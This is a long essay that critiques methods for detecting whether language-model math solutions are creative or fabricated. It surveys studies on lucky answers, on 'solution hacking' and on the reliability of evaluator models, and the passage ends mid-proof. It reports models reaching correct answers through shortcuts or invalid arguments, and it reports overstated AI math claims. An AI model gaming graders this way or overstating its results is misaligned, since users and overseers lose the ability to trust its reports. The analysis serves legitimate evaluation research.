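Suppose a model writes solution B but adds up $1 + 1 + 3$ as 6 and so answers 64. The lemma is right, the method is new relative to the references, and a reader could fix the sum in seconds. An answer check rejects this solution and accepts D, the opposite of what someone looking for new methods would want.

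Kim and colleagues used two evaluator models instead of an answer key. They counted a solution as hallucinated unless both models judged it correct. This at least makes it possible to catch D.

### How common are lucky answers?

Several teams have measured how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues looked at problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human grades for 5,062 model-written proofs, some for problems that also have a final answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) located the first false step in solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for "solution hacking", where a model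 gets the right answer through a shortcut such as guessing or searching instead of the derivation the problem is meant to test.

| Study | Models | Sample | Graders | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | o1, o1-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 | Problems with a final answer, from 455 IMO shortlist problems | Seven people with national olympiad medals or PhD-level training | 86–100% not fully correct |
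| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, among six models | 112 contest problems with final answers | 13 judges who had been to the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it | 8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and almost 30% (o3) without a correct proof |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 | 3,528 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry | Three language models, checked against experts | 8.2–44.1% hacked |
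| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 237 solutions to 79 physics questions, 154 with right answers | Physicists and two language models, with the lead author settling disagreements | 15.6% with a false step, 1.3% whose argument fails |

The rates from Mahdavi and colleagues are so high partly because of the problems. A typical shortlist problem asks for all functions that satisfy an equation. Trying a few simple forms may quickly give the answer $f(x) = kx$, but most of the work is in proving that there are no others. The sample also seems small, since the percentages for o1 would fit 26 problems, with eight right answers and one fully correct solution. All five models are long out of date.

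The figures from Dekoninck and colleagues are the most relevant to contest solutions. Their judges had guidelines on which omissions to tolerate, and two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. From this, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single judge errs on about 5% of proofs. The 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore not far above what grading errors alone might produce, but the figure for o3 is much too high for such errors to explain.

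A hacked solution in the study by Ren and colleagues can be sound. One of their problems asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, searched for primes nearby and multiplied candidates until six gave that product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the search replaces the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right. This solution belongs in the same cell as A and B, and it might be creative if the references used a different method. Other hacks, such as recalling a plausible formula and checking it against one condition, are unsound.

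Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. On 300 solutions labeled by experts, the model judges missed 39% of the hacks but wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. However, that sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, and with the same error rates the judges would overcount whenever hacks made up less than about 30% of all solutions. The lowest rate, 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also measured under a stricter rule. Gemini was one of the three judges and couldn't vote on its own solutions, so both of the other judges had to flag a solution for it to count, instead of any two of three.

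How many solutions count as unsound depends heavily on what "unsound" means. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers, but only two had an error that undermined the argument. In eight of the others, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven it concerned a side claim, and in seven it was a numerical or algebraic error that didn't affect the result. One of the two seriously flawed solutions was for a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also goes down, so the model was right by luck, as in solution D.

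### The case for judging by the answer

Comparing a final answer with a key takes almost no effort, and people rarely disagree about the result. The physicists and the language models in the study by Yeadon and colleagues agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions that both had labeled. They agreed on whether the reasoning contained an error for 79.3%, and when both named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. A label based on reasoning is closer to what a user wants to know, but it is noisier.

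Whether the answer is correct also gives some evidence about the reasoning. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) found that models usually got both the answer and the justification right or both wrong. In one of the exceptions, four of the eight models answered a problem correctly, but none of the four justified the answer properly. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test with research-level problems, reports a correlation of 0.51 between models' scores on final answers and the progress human graders saw in their proofs. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 75% on final answers and produced a complete solution in 49% of cases, though the two figures may not cover the same questions.

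Answer checking should therefore work well if lucky answers are rare, as they probably are on easy problems. Ren and colleagues flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems as hacks, compared with 28.3% for olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for HLE (these rates include wrong answers). Many of the problems in CLAWS come from school contests, which suggests a rate towards the lower end of this range.

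CLAWS probably has more lucky answers than the difficulty of its problems would suggest, for two reasons. First, its prompt contains solutions that end in the answer, whereas the models tested by Ren and Yeadon's teams had to find the answer themselves. Second, the prompt requires a new solution and doesn't give the model the option of saying that it can't find one. When Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, the strictest version of the instruction reduced the share of right answers from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems.

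Even a low rate of invalid solutions with correct answers could affect a large share of the creative class, because that class is small. In the DeepSeek-Math test set, 616 solutions passed as correct, and 160 of them were labeled creative. Suppose the check had used only final answers, and 8% of the 616, or 49 solutions, had reached the right answer by an invalid argument. If these were spread evenly, they would make up 8% of the creative class. But invented arguments tend to differ from the references, so most of them would probably be labeled creative. If all 49 were, they would make up 31% of the class. At the 1.3% rate that Yeadon and colleagues found, invalid solutions would make up at most 5% of the class.

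## Why novel correct solutions look like fabrications

An invented argument usually differs from the references, so someone has to check the mathematics to keep it out of the creative class. A white-box detector doesn't check any mathematics. It uses numbers that the model computed while writing, and there is a simple argument that the most common of these numbers can't separate solution B, which lifts the exponent, from solution D, which rests on an invented rule:

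1. A creative solution departs from what the model usually writes.
2. A fabricated solution also departs from what the model usually writes.
3. Uncertainty scores, which summarize the token probabilities, measure this departure.
4. Therefore, uncertainty scores can't separate creative solutions from fabricated ones.

Suppose a model factors the expression in 90 of 100 attempts, uses the lifting-the-exponent lemma in five, and makes up a rule in the other five. The lemma and the made-up rule are then equally rare, so any rarity threshold that flags the made-up rule also flags the lemma.

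In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) give examples from outside mathematics. They gave models one impossible premise and had them work out its consequences in an otherwise normal world. When told that every cup remembers the last drink poured into it, a model wrote that people would stop sharing cups. When told that footsteps glow for a minute, a model wrote about flooring that enhances the glow and security systems that detect it. The scoring program gave both answers the top score for imagination, but it also gave the second answer the top score for breaking the rules, because the premise doesn't include machines that detect or amplify the glow. This verdict is debatable, since ordinary cameras detect light. Either way, as Tang and colleagues point out, a score that measures only the distance from obvious answers can't separate the two.

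The conclusion follows only if creative and fabricated solutions are about equally unusual, which the argument does not show. If the model lifts the exponent once in 20 attempts and makes up a rule once in 1,000, for example, a score could separate B from D.

Suppose a score identifies typical solutions perfectly but can't distinguish creative solutions from hallucinated ones. Its F1 is 100% for the typical class. Assigning the remaining solutions to the other two classes is guesswork, and the F1 scores from guessing between two classes add up to at most 100%. The macro F1, which is the average over all three classes, is therefore at most 200/3, or 66.7%. Of the DeepSeek-Math test solutions, 160 are creative and 798 are hallucinated, so a solution that this score marked as unusual would have about a 17% chance of being creative.

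### Simonton's measure

A formula by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton makes the argument more precise. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, defines the creativity of an idea as

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v),$$

where all three quantities run from 0 to 1:

- $p$ is the idea's initial probability. It is 1 if the idea comes to mind immediately and 0 if it doesn't come up at all in the first attempt at the problem.
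- $u$ is the idea's final usefulness, from completely useless to meeting every requirement.
- $v$ is how much the person already knew about that usefulness. It is 0 for complete ignorance, around 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full knowledge.

Simonton calls $1-p$ originality and $1-v$ surprise. The standard definition of creativity includes only originality and effectiveness. Simonton argues that without $v$, a lucky guess looks the same as expertise, because both produce a useful idea immediately.

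High scores are rare because the score is the product of the three factors. For example, an original idea ($p = 0.1$) that is very useful ($u = 0.9$) and began as an informed hunch ($v = 0.5$) scores only 0.41 in Simonton's *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022).

For the contest problem, the values might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Solution | $p$ | $u$ | $v$ | $c$ |
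|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| B, creative | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.855 |
| D, fabricated | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

B and D have the same $p$ and $v$, so any score computed from only $p$ and $v$ is the same for both. For example, $(1-p)(1-v)$ is 0.855 for each. They differ only in $u$, and finding $u$ requires checking the reasoning.

D's score depends on what $u$ measures. If only the final answer matters, D has $u = 1$ and is as creative as B. Simonton suggests that $u$ could be the proportion of requirements an idea meets, as when Thomas Edison needed a lamp filament that met several specifications. If a right answer and a sound argument each count for half, D has $u = 0.5$ and $c = 0.43$, more than forty times the score of A. D scores zero only if $u$ is zero whenever the argument is unsound.

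Simonton discusses the similar case of a perpetual motion machine. The design may be ingenious and the inventor may not know that it can't work, but $u = 0$ and so $c = 0$. Creative ideas have a low $v$, meaning their usefulness is uncertain in advance, so Simonton argues that the person must always test them afterwards. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) describe this as assessing an idea's usefulness twice, before and after its consequences are known, and use the difference to show how much was learned. For a contest solution, the second assessment is checking the proof.

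Simonton's quantities describe one person's thinking, and not all of them carry over to a language model. A reasonable equivalent of $p$ is how often the model uses a method over many attempts. The equivalent of $v$ is much less clear. The formula helps show what an uncertainty score lacks, but it isn't a detector.

### Objections to the premises

A creative solution in the CLAWS scheme doesn't have to be improbable, because the model may regularly use a method that the references lack, such as direct multiplication. Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, which here includes an instruction to write something different from two factoring solutions. A model that follows the instruction well should assign a low probability to a third factoring solution and a fairly high one to a new method, so A might be the unusual one. Perplexity barely separated creative from uncreative texts in the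 earlier comparison, which is consistent with this objection.

If this is right, creative solutions look more like typical ones than like fabrications. Filtering out improbable text would then remove fewer creative solutions than the argument suggests, but an uncertainty score still wouldn't distinguish them from typical ones.

Fabrications don't have to be improbable either. Simonton's list of extreme cases includes ideas with a high $p$, a $u$ near zero and a low $v$, which are confident errors. Solution C would be such an error if the model routinely applied the formula for odd primes without checking that the prime is odd.

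Some recent evidence suggests that such errors are common. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models for scientific ideas and counted the "defective" answers, those with factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4, which makes a model favour its more probable tokens, roughly halved the share of defective answers for three models. But the share fell only from 5.0% to 4.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 8.7% to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. If defective answers came mainly from improbable tokens, the drop should have been larger for these two models.

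Tang and colleagues compared 43 models at a temperature of 0.85 and at 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. The models' ranking by hallucination changed little (rank correlation 0.88), while their ranking by imagination changed much more (0.59). Hallucination therefore seems to be a fairly stable tendency of a model rather than mainly an effect of random sampling.

Both results are indirect evidence, because neither team reported the probability of the fabricated text itself. The study of internet standards described earlier gives more direct evidence. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same kind of wrong answer to most of the template questions, and an error that a model repeats that often can't be improbable for that model. These were factual errors, however, and false steps in a proof may be different.

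Uncertainty scores are even less reliable when fabrications are confident, because the scores would group them with typical solutions. A filter that removed improbable text would therefore keep C and might still remove B.

The most promising objection is that a model's internal state contains more than its token probabilities. An uncertainty score reduces each step to one or two numbers, and two solutions with the same average probability can have very different hidden states.

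*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* offers some evidence that this extra information is relevant to creativity. It used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to predict whether the model would write an unusual program. The probes used values from about 40% of the way through the program, and probes on early layers predicted creativity better than those on late layers.

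The training data contained only programs that worked and obeyed the task's restrictions. This stopped the probes from succeeding just by recognizing broken code, but it also means they were never trained to separate creative programs from fabricated ones. The paper plots each layer's result relative to the best layer's, so the plot doesn't show how accurate the best layer was. Probes also didn't transfer between models. When the researchers used probes to steer Qwen-coder towards more creative programs, those trained on Qwen-coder's own output worked, but those trained on LLaMA 8B failed.

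Kim and colleagues instead use attention, hypothesizing that the class of a solution depends on which parts of the prompt the model attends to most while writing it. For example, a model writing B might attend mostly to the problem, because the formula uses 13, 11 and 4, while a model writing D might attend more to the references, from which it copies the 32. The argument from probability doesn't rule out such a difference, but gives no reason to expect one. Even if the difference exists, someone has to find out which attention patterns go with sound solutions, and Kim and colleagues use labelled examples for this. The check that supplies $u$ is therefore still needed, but it is done in advance and on other solutions.

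### Do creativity and hallucination rise and fall together?

If creative and fabricated solutions came from the same tendency to depart from the usual, a model that produced more of one would produce more of the other. Simonton's theory predicts something like this for people, since a scientist who wants more creative ideas has to risk more failed ones. One version of the theory held that a person's ratio of successes to attempts doesn't depend on how much they produce, although Simonton acknowledges that several studies have challenged this.

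*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (December 2025) tested the idea by applying three techniques for reducing hallucination:

- In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them and revises.
- DoLa compares the model's predictions at an early layer and at the last one, and favours tokens that have become more probable in between.
- Retrieval adds documents to the prompt.

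The tests were 199 programming problems, each with around 30 human solutions and up to five forbidden techniques, and 50 story prompts, each with up to 39 constraints. The models had from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Chain-of-verification increased divergent creativity for most models. The gain on programming problems was 2–4% for two models and up to 12.5% for the smallest, and the gain on stories was 2–8%. DoLa usually reduced divergent creativity, by less than 3% on programming and up to 8% on stories. Retrieval, which the researchers used only for programming, raised or lowered the score by up to 5%. They suspect that the retrieved documents, mostly coding tutorials, were barely relevant to the problems.

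The study didn't measure hallucination, so it can't show how much each technique reduced it or whether a larger reduction went with a larger change in creativity. The programming measure also ignores correctness. If $T$ is the set of techniques in a program and $\hat{T}$ the set found in the human solutions, the score is

$$\frac{|T \setminus \hat{T}|}{|T|}.$$

A program with four techniques, one of which no human used, scores 25% whether or not it runs. Some of the gain from chain-of-verification could therefore come from new techniques that don't work.

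Yang and colleagues (December 2025) measured errors. They gave six models 100 open-ended tasks from ten scientific fields, collected ten answers per task from each model, and had other language models rate the answers from 1 to 5. An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. The name is misleading, because these are answers the judges considered creative, and they may contain nothing false.

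The table gives the percentage of intelligent hallucinations, followed by the percentage of defective ones:

| Model | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with retrieval | Relaxed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 / 1.2 | 49.0 / 0.2 | 71.1 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 / 3.2 | 9.8 / 2.2 | 22.2 / 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 / 1.3 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 18.6 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0 / 1.7 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 10.4 / 1.2 |
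| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2 / 8.7 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.3 / 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 8.3 / 2.6 |

Retrieval reduced the percentages of both creative and defective answers for every model, and so did a lower temperature for the five models that allow one. We would expect this if the two kinds of answer had a common source. But the relaxed prompt increased creative answers and reduced defective ones in all six models, so one can rise while the other falls.

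The result for the relaxed prompt is less impressive than it looks because the prompt told the models to prioritize innovation and value, and the judges scored originality and value. Feasibility, which the prompt didn't emphasize, fell for all six models. The answers were also no longer than 70 tokens, which leaves little room for an argument to go wrong.

Tang and colleagues (September 2026) compared models with one another instead of changing their settings. They gave the same 80 items to 79 models from 18 providers. A fixed program scored the 6,229 usable answers for both imagination and hallucination. An answer scored highly for imagination only if it was new and the prompt supported it. For example, a story task came with a sheet of facts, and the model could add dialogue and sensory detail but no new facts.

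Models that scored higher on imagination tended to score lower on hallucination, with an overall correlation of −0.41. The correlation was also negative on each of the 55 items with enough variation to test, and the median was −0.63. The researchers also paired seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination and scored each pair in three ways. Of the 189 correlations, 23 passed all the statistical tests, and 22 of these were negative. Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination.

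That conclusion is too strong. The overall correlation shrank to −0.09 after controlling for general capability, although the control may remove too much because it partly consists of imagination scores. In the ratings of two human annotators, the correlation was only −0.14. Differences between models accounted for just 0.41% of the variation in imagination scores, compared with 74.5% for differences between items.

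The scoring also makes a negative correlation likely. A model that keeps to the fact sheet scores higher on imagination and lower on hallucination, so one skill moves the two scores in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the strongest pairs as "a single operation read from two sides". They made sure the two scores in these pairs had no components in common, but different components can still measure the same skill.

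The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define creativity differently. The programming score in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* rewards anything new, even if it is broken. Yang and colleagues also require value and feasibility, and Tang and colleagues require support from the prompt. The more correctness a definition requires, the more likely creativity and hallucination are to move in opposite directions. Under the CLAWS scheme, only correct solutions can count as creative, so a model that makes more mistakes has fewer solutions that could qualify. A fairer comparison would use the share of correct solutions that are novel, which Ye and colleagues report for CreativeMath, because this share doesn't have to fall when mistakes become more common.

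None of these results shows whether individual creative and fabricated solutions look alike, which matters because a detector has to classify one solution at a time. The correlations describe how often models produce each kind. A model might write many creative solutions and few fabricated ones and still give both the same average token probability.

### Research mathematics

Unlike contest problems, problems in research mathematics may have no known answer or solution, so it is harder to establish both that a result is new and that it is correct.

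In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. The claim relied on a website that lists some of Erdős's problems as open, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. The solutions were new relative to Bloom's list, just as B is new relative to two references.

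A year later the main problem was correctness. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

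Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

The CLAWS scheme would put a whole paper in the hallucinated class for a sign error, even though that is a slip rather than an invented rule. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised are 2.4% of the total, but the share with errors is probably higher, because nobody could have checked hundreds of research papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also called on OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve,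 which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model produced a convincing but false proof.

Other language models aren't yet a reliable substitute for expert checks. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT to assess one of the headline results. GPT-5.6 Sol called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). The result may be wrong, but a model might give the same verdict on a correct proof that it couldn't follow.

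Machine-checked proofs are a better way to find $u$. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so a proof with a sign error that mattered would fail. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in the OpenAI release have a Lean proof, and Sutherland's concern is mostly about the rest.

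Lean checks only the code it is given. Suppose someone tries to verify solution D by writing in Lean that 32 is the largest power of 2 dividing $13^4 - 11^4$. Lean can confirm this by direct calculation. The Lean proof is valid, but it doesn't reveal the error in D's written argument because the invented rule never appears in the code. To catch the error, the formal version has to follow the written argument and include the rule as a step.

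Something like this happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI released the solution in September 2026 with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case Lean has verified only one.

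Even when the code and the text agree, mathematicians may dispute what has been proved. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which is central to particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical structure. A committee of five physicists at first withheld the 1,147-page proof and later released it with assessments. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, says the assessments of the Yang–Mills part mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. OpenAI described part of the material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, but according to the critic, the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. The critic had only looked through the material, but if the objection is right, Lean couldn't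 have detected the problem, because the code can be valid for a construction that isn't the one physicists were looking for.

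## What "without labels" means and where the labels come from

Lean can check a proof without labelled examples because it applies fixed rules. White-box detectors have no such rules and usually learn from labelled examples. Papers still often advertise detection "without labels", which can mean three different things:

1. No human labels: nobody read the solutions and judged them.
2. No label for the new solution: the detector can classify a solution that no person or other model has judged.
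3. No labels at any stage: neither building nor running the detector involves verdicts on which solutions are correct.

CLAWS needs a labeled calibration set to compute the average position of each class. It needs no label for a new solution, and it works without human evaluation, as Kim and colleagues claim.

It is normal to classify a new solution without a label for it. A spam filter does the same with new emails, but people had to label the old emails it was trained on. Even a detector built without any labels needs some for testing, because there is no other way to find out how often it is right.

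### How two models label a solution

The labels for CLAWS come from two evaluators, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each evaluator first receives the problem, the reference solutions and the new solution, and checks whether the new solution leads to the same results as the references. The solution counts as hallucinated unless it passes both checks. If it passes, each evaluator receives the texts again, together with the five criteria for when two solutions differ, and classifies the new solution as novel or not. The solution counts as creative if at least one evaluator classifies it as novel, and as typical otherwise.

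A solution therefore counts as correct only if both evaluators judge it correct, but it counts as novel if either judges it novel. Kim and colleagues chose this rule because creativity is partly subjective, and they worried that requiring agreement would overlook creative solutions. The rule also produces more false alarms. Suppose each evaluator mistakes 5% of familiar solutions for novel ones, independently of the other. The rule then labels 9.75% of familiar solutions creative, or about 49 out of 500. That is a lot compared with DeepSeek-Math's creative class, which has only 160 solutions in the test set.

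The stricter rule for correctness can also mislabel creative solutions. An evaluator may reject an unfamiliar argument because it can't follow it, and one rejection is enough to label a solution like B, which lifts the exponent, as hallucinated.

The wording of the correctness question is a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues describe this step as checking whether a solution is mathematically correct, but the question is whether its result matches those of the reference solutions, and solution D's does, despite its invented rule. The example prompt in their appendix, presumably by mistake, pairs the problem about $13^4 - 11^4$ with reference solutions and a new solution to a different problem, counting the factors of 36 that are multiples of 4. All of these solutions reach 3, so the literal answer to the question is yes, even though none of them solves the stated problem.

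The evaluators may well read the question more strictly than that, but the two CreativeMath solutions described earlier, one rejected and one accepted, suggest that the wording doesn't reliably make them check the argument.

### How many solutions get each label

The evaluators labelled 46,528 solutions from five models. About half are hallucinated, 38% are typical and 13% are creative. The table shows the counts for the calibration set and the main test set, which both use problems from CreativeMath. The other test solutions are for 4,545 further contest problems.

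| Model | Calibration: hallucinated / typical / creative | Test: hallucinated / typical / creative | Creative share of correct test solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 868 / 649 / 206 | 798 / 456 / 160 | 26% |
| Mathstral | 1,192 / 437 / 175 | 961 / 337 / 154 | 31% |
| OpenMath2 | 923 / 785 / 103 | 815 / 551 / 97 | 15% |
| OREAL | 1,244 / 379 / 83 | 932 / 369 / 89 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 631 / 752 / 324 | 578 / 579 / 203 | 26% |

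The last column leaves out the hallucinated class. For DeepSeek-Math it is 160 out of 616, and for OpenMath2 97 out of 648.

These shares don't reliably rank the models by creativity, because Kim and colleagues used different temperatures for some models to encourage creative solutions. They used 1.0 for OpenMath2, 0.25 for Mathstral and 0.7 for the other three. OpenMath2, which had the most randomness, has the lowest creative share, and Mathstral, which had the least, has the highest. This isn't evidence that randomness reduces creativity, since there are only five models and they differ in many other ways.

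The calibration set covers only 29 problems. Each model wrote 20 solutions for each prompt, and a problem with several human solutions can produce several prompts, so the set contains about 1,700 to 1,800 solutions per model. But solutions to the same prompt share the same problem and references, so a quirk of one geometry problem could affect dozens of calibration examples at once.

Labelling even this set took 5,156 verdicts for DeepSeek-Math, because two evaluators each checked 1,723 solutions for correctness and then judged the novelty of the 855 that passed. Using CLAWS with a new model requires a similar labelled set, unless class centres from one model also work for another.

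### What the agreement figure means

Kim and colleagues measured how well the two evaluators agreed with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of solutions on which the evaluators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its number of yeses but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Correcting for chance is useful when one verdict is rare. For example, two evaluators that each call a random 5% of solutions novel will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be around 0.

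Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.741, which they describe as substantial agreement. They don't specify which solutions it covers, but they use it to defend the one-vote rule, so it probably measures agreement about novelty.

If so, it leaves room for a fair amount of disagreement. Of DeepSeek-Math's 616 correct test solutions, 160 received at least one vote for novelty. Suppose that 106 of them received both votes and that the other 54 were split evenly, with 27 votes from each evaluator. Each evaluator then said yes to 133 solutions. They agreed on 562 of 616, so $p_o$ is 91.2%. Chance agreement is

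$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{133}{616}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{483}{616}\right)^2 \approx 66.1\%,$$

which gives a kappa of 0.741. On these assumptions, a third of the creative labels rest on a single vote. The result is almost the same if one evaluator cast all 54 of the disputed votes. Requiring both votes would have reduced the creative share from 26% to 17%.

None of this shows whether the verdicts are right. Two evaluators that looked only at the final answer would agree perfectly on correctness and accept D every time. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated the error rate of human judges from how often they disagreed, which assumes that the judges err independently. Two language models that learned from similar text and answer the same prompt may well make the same mistakes.

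Checking how accurate model judges are requires having experts judge a sample of the solutions. Ren and colleagues did this and found that their model judges had missed 39% of the solutions that experts flagged as hacked. Kim and colleagues didn't do a comparable check.

This matters for the test results as well as the calibration, because the same two evaluators labelled both sets. The test scores measure how well CLAWS predicts their verdicts, so a perfect score would mean that it reproduces all of them, including the mistakes. CLAWS therefore can't outperform the evaluators on this test, but after calibration it has the advantage of not needing to call them.

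### The case for machine labels, and a known bias

Kim and colleagues give several reasons for using evaluator models. Judging 46,528 solutions by hand would have taken mathematicians too much time and money. They cite earlier studies that they say validated language models as judges of creativity. People wrote all of the reference solutions, so the labels indirectly reflect human creativity. They also required the evaluators to explain each verdict, which they think reduces the risk of arbitrary labels.

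Cost is a convincing reason not to label the full dataset by hand, but it doesn't justify skipping a sample. Two mathematicians could judge a few hundred solutions, enough to estimate the evaluators' error rate.

Even with human references, the evaluators may compare solutions poorly. Explanations also offer limited protection, because a model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict. One of the two explanations that Kim and colleagues print gives the verdict before the reasons, so the reasons may have been written to justify the verdict rather than to reach it. Explanations would still help a person audit the labels.

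There is evidence that automatic creativity scores can reflect style rather than substance. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025) used a version of the Alternative Uses Task, in which people or models suggest unusual uses for everyday objects. They scored responses from seven language models and 30 people with four automatic tools. They then reworded the models' responses to be less verbose, keeping the ideas the same, and scored them again.

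Before rewording, the models' responses scored much higher on originality than the human ones, with a median difference of 1.46 standard deviations. Rewording reduced the difference to 0.80, so almost half of the models' advantage came from how they phrased their ideas. The rest may reflect better ideas, or stylistic features that the rewording didn't remove.

This is only indirect evidence about CLAWS, because the four tools score the originality of short responses, whereas o4-mini and Gemini compare whole solutions with references. But a similar bias would do more harm in mathematics, where the same argument can take three lines or thirty. For example, the padded rewrite of solution A could get its one vote for novelty just because it is longer.

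### Can a detector learn from correct examples alone?

Correct solutions are easy to find, since contest archives contain thousands of them. Collecting wrong solutions and confirming that they are wrong takes more work. However, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector cannot, in general, learn from correct solutions alone.

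Their theorem is about a game with a list of candidate "languages" $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, each a set of statements that might be exactly the true ones. An adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$, as the truth. The adversary also picks a set $G$, which represents everything the language model can output. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

At each step, the adversary reveals one more statement from $K$, in any order, as long as every statement in $K$ eventually appears. The detector may make finitely many queries, each checking whether a particular statement belongs to $G$ or to one of the candidates, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some step on, all its guesses are right. It doesn't have to identify that step, and it can use unlimited computation.

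Even this generous version can be impossible, as a simple example shows. Suppose the statements are the whole numbers, and either all of them are true or all but one are. The model outputs every number, so it hallucinates if and only if one of the numbers is false.

The adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector guesses that the model doesn't hallucinate. The detector must eventually guess this, since the list might go on to include every number. The adversary then skips the next number and lists the ones after it. Now the truth might be every number except the skipped one, so the detector must eventually guess that the model does hallucinate. The adversary then lists the skipped number and starts again from the next new one. Every number eventually appears, so the model doesn't hallucinate, but the detector changes its guess infinitely many times.

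Contest solutions raise the same difficulty. If a detector is trained only on correct solutions and none of them uses the lifting-the-exponent lemma, the method might be missing because it is invalid or because it hasn't come up yet.

Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is possible for a list of candidates exactly when identification is possible, which means that some procedure can eventually settle on the right candidate from the same examples. The proof has two directions:

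- Given a procedure for identification, the detector uses its current guess for $K$ and checks a growing list of statements for one that the model can output but the guess doesn't contain. Once the guess is right, any hallucination will turn up after finitely many checks.
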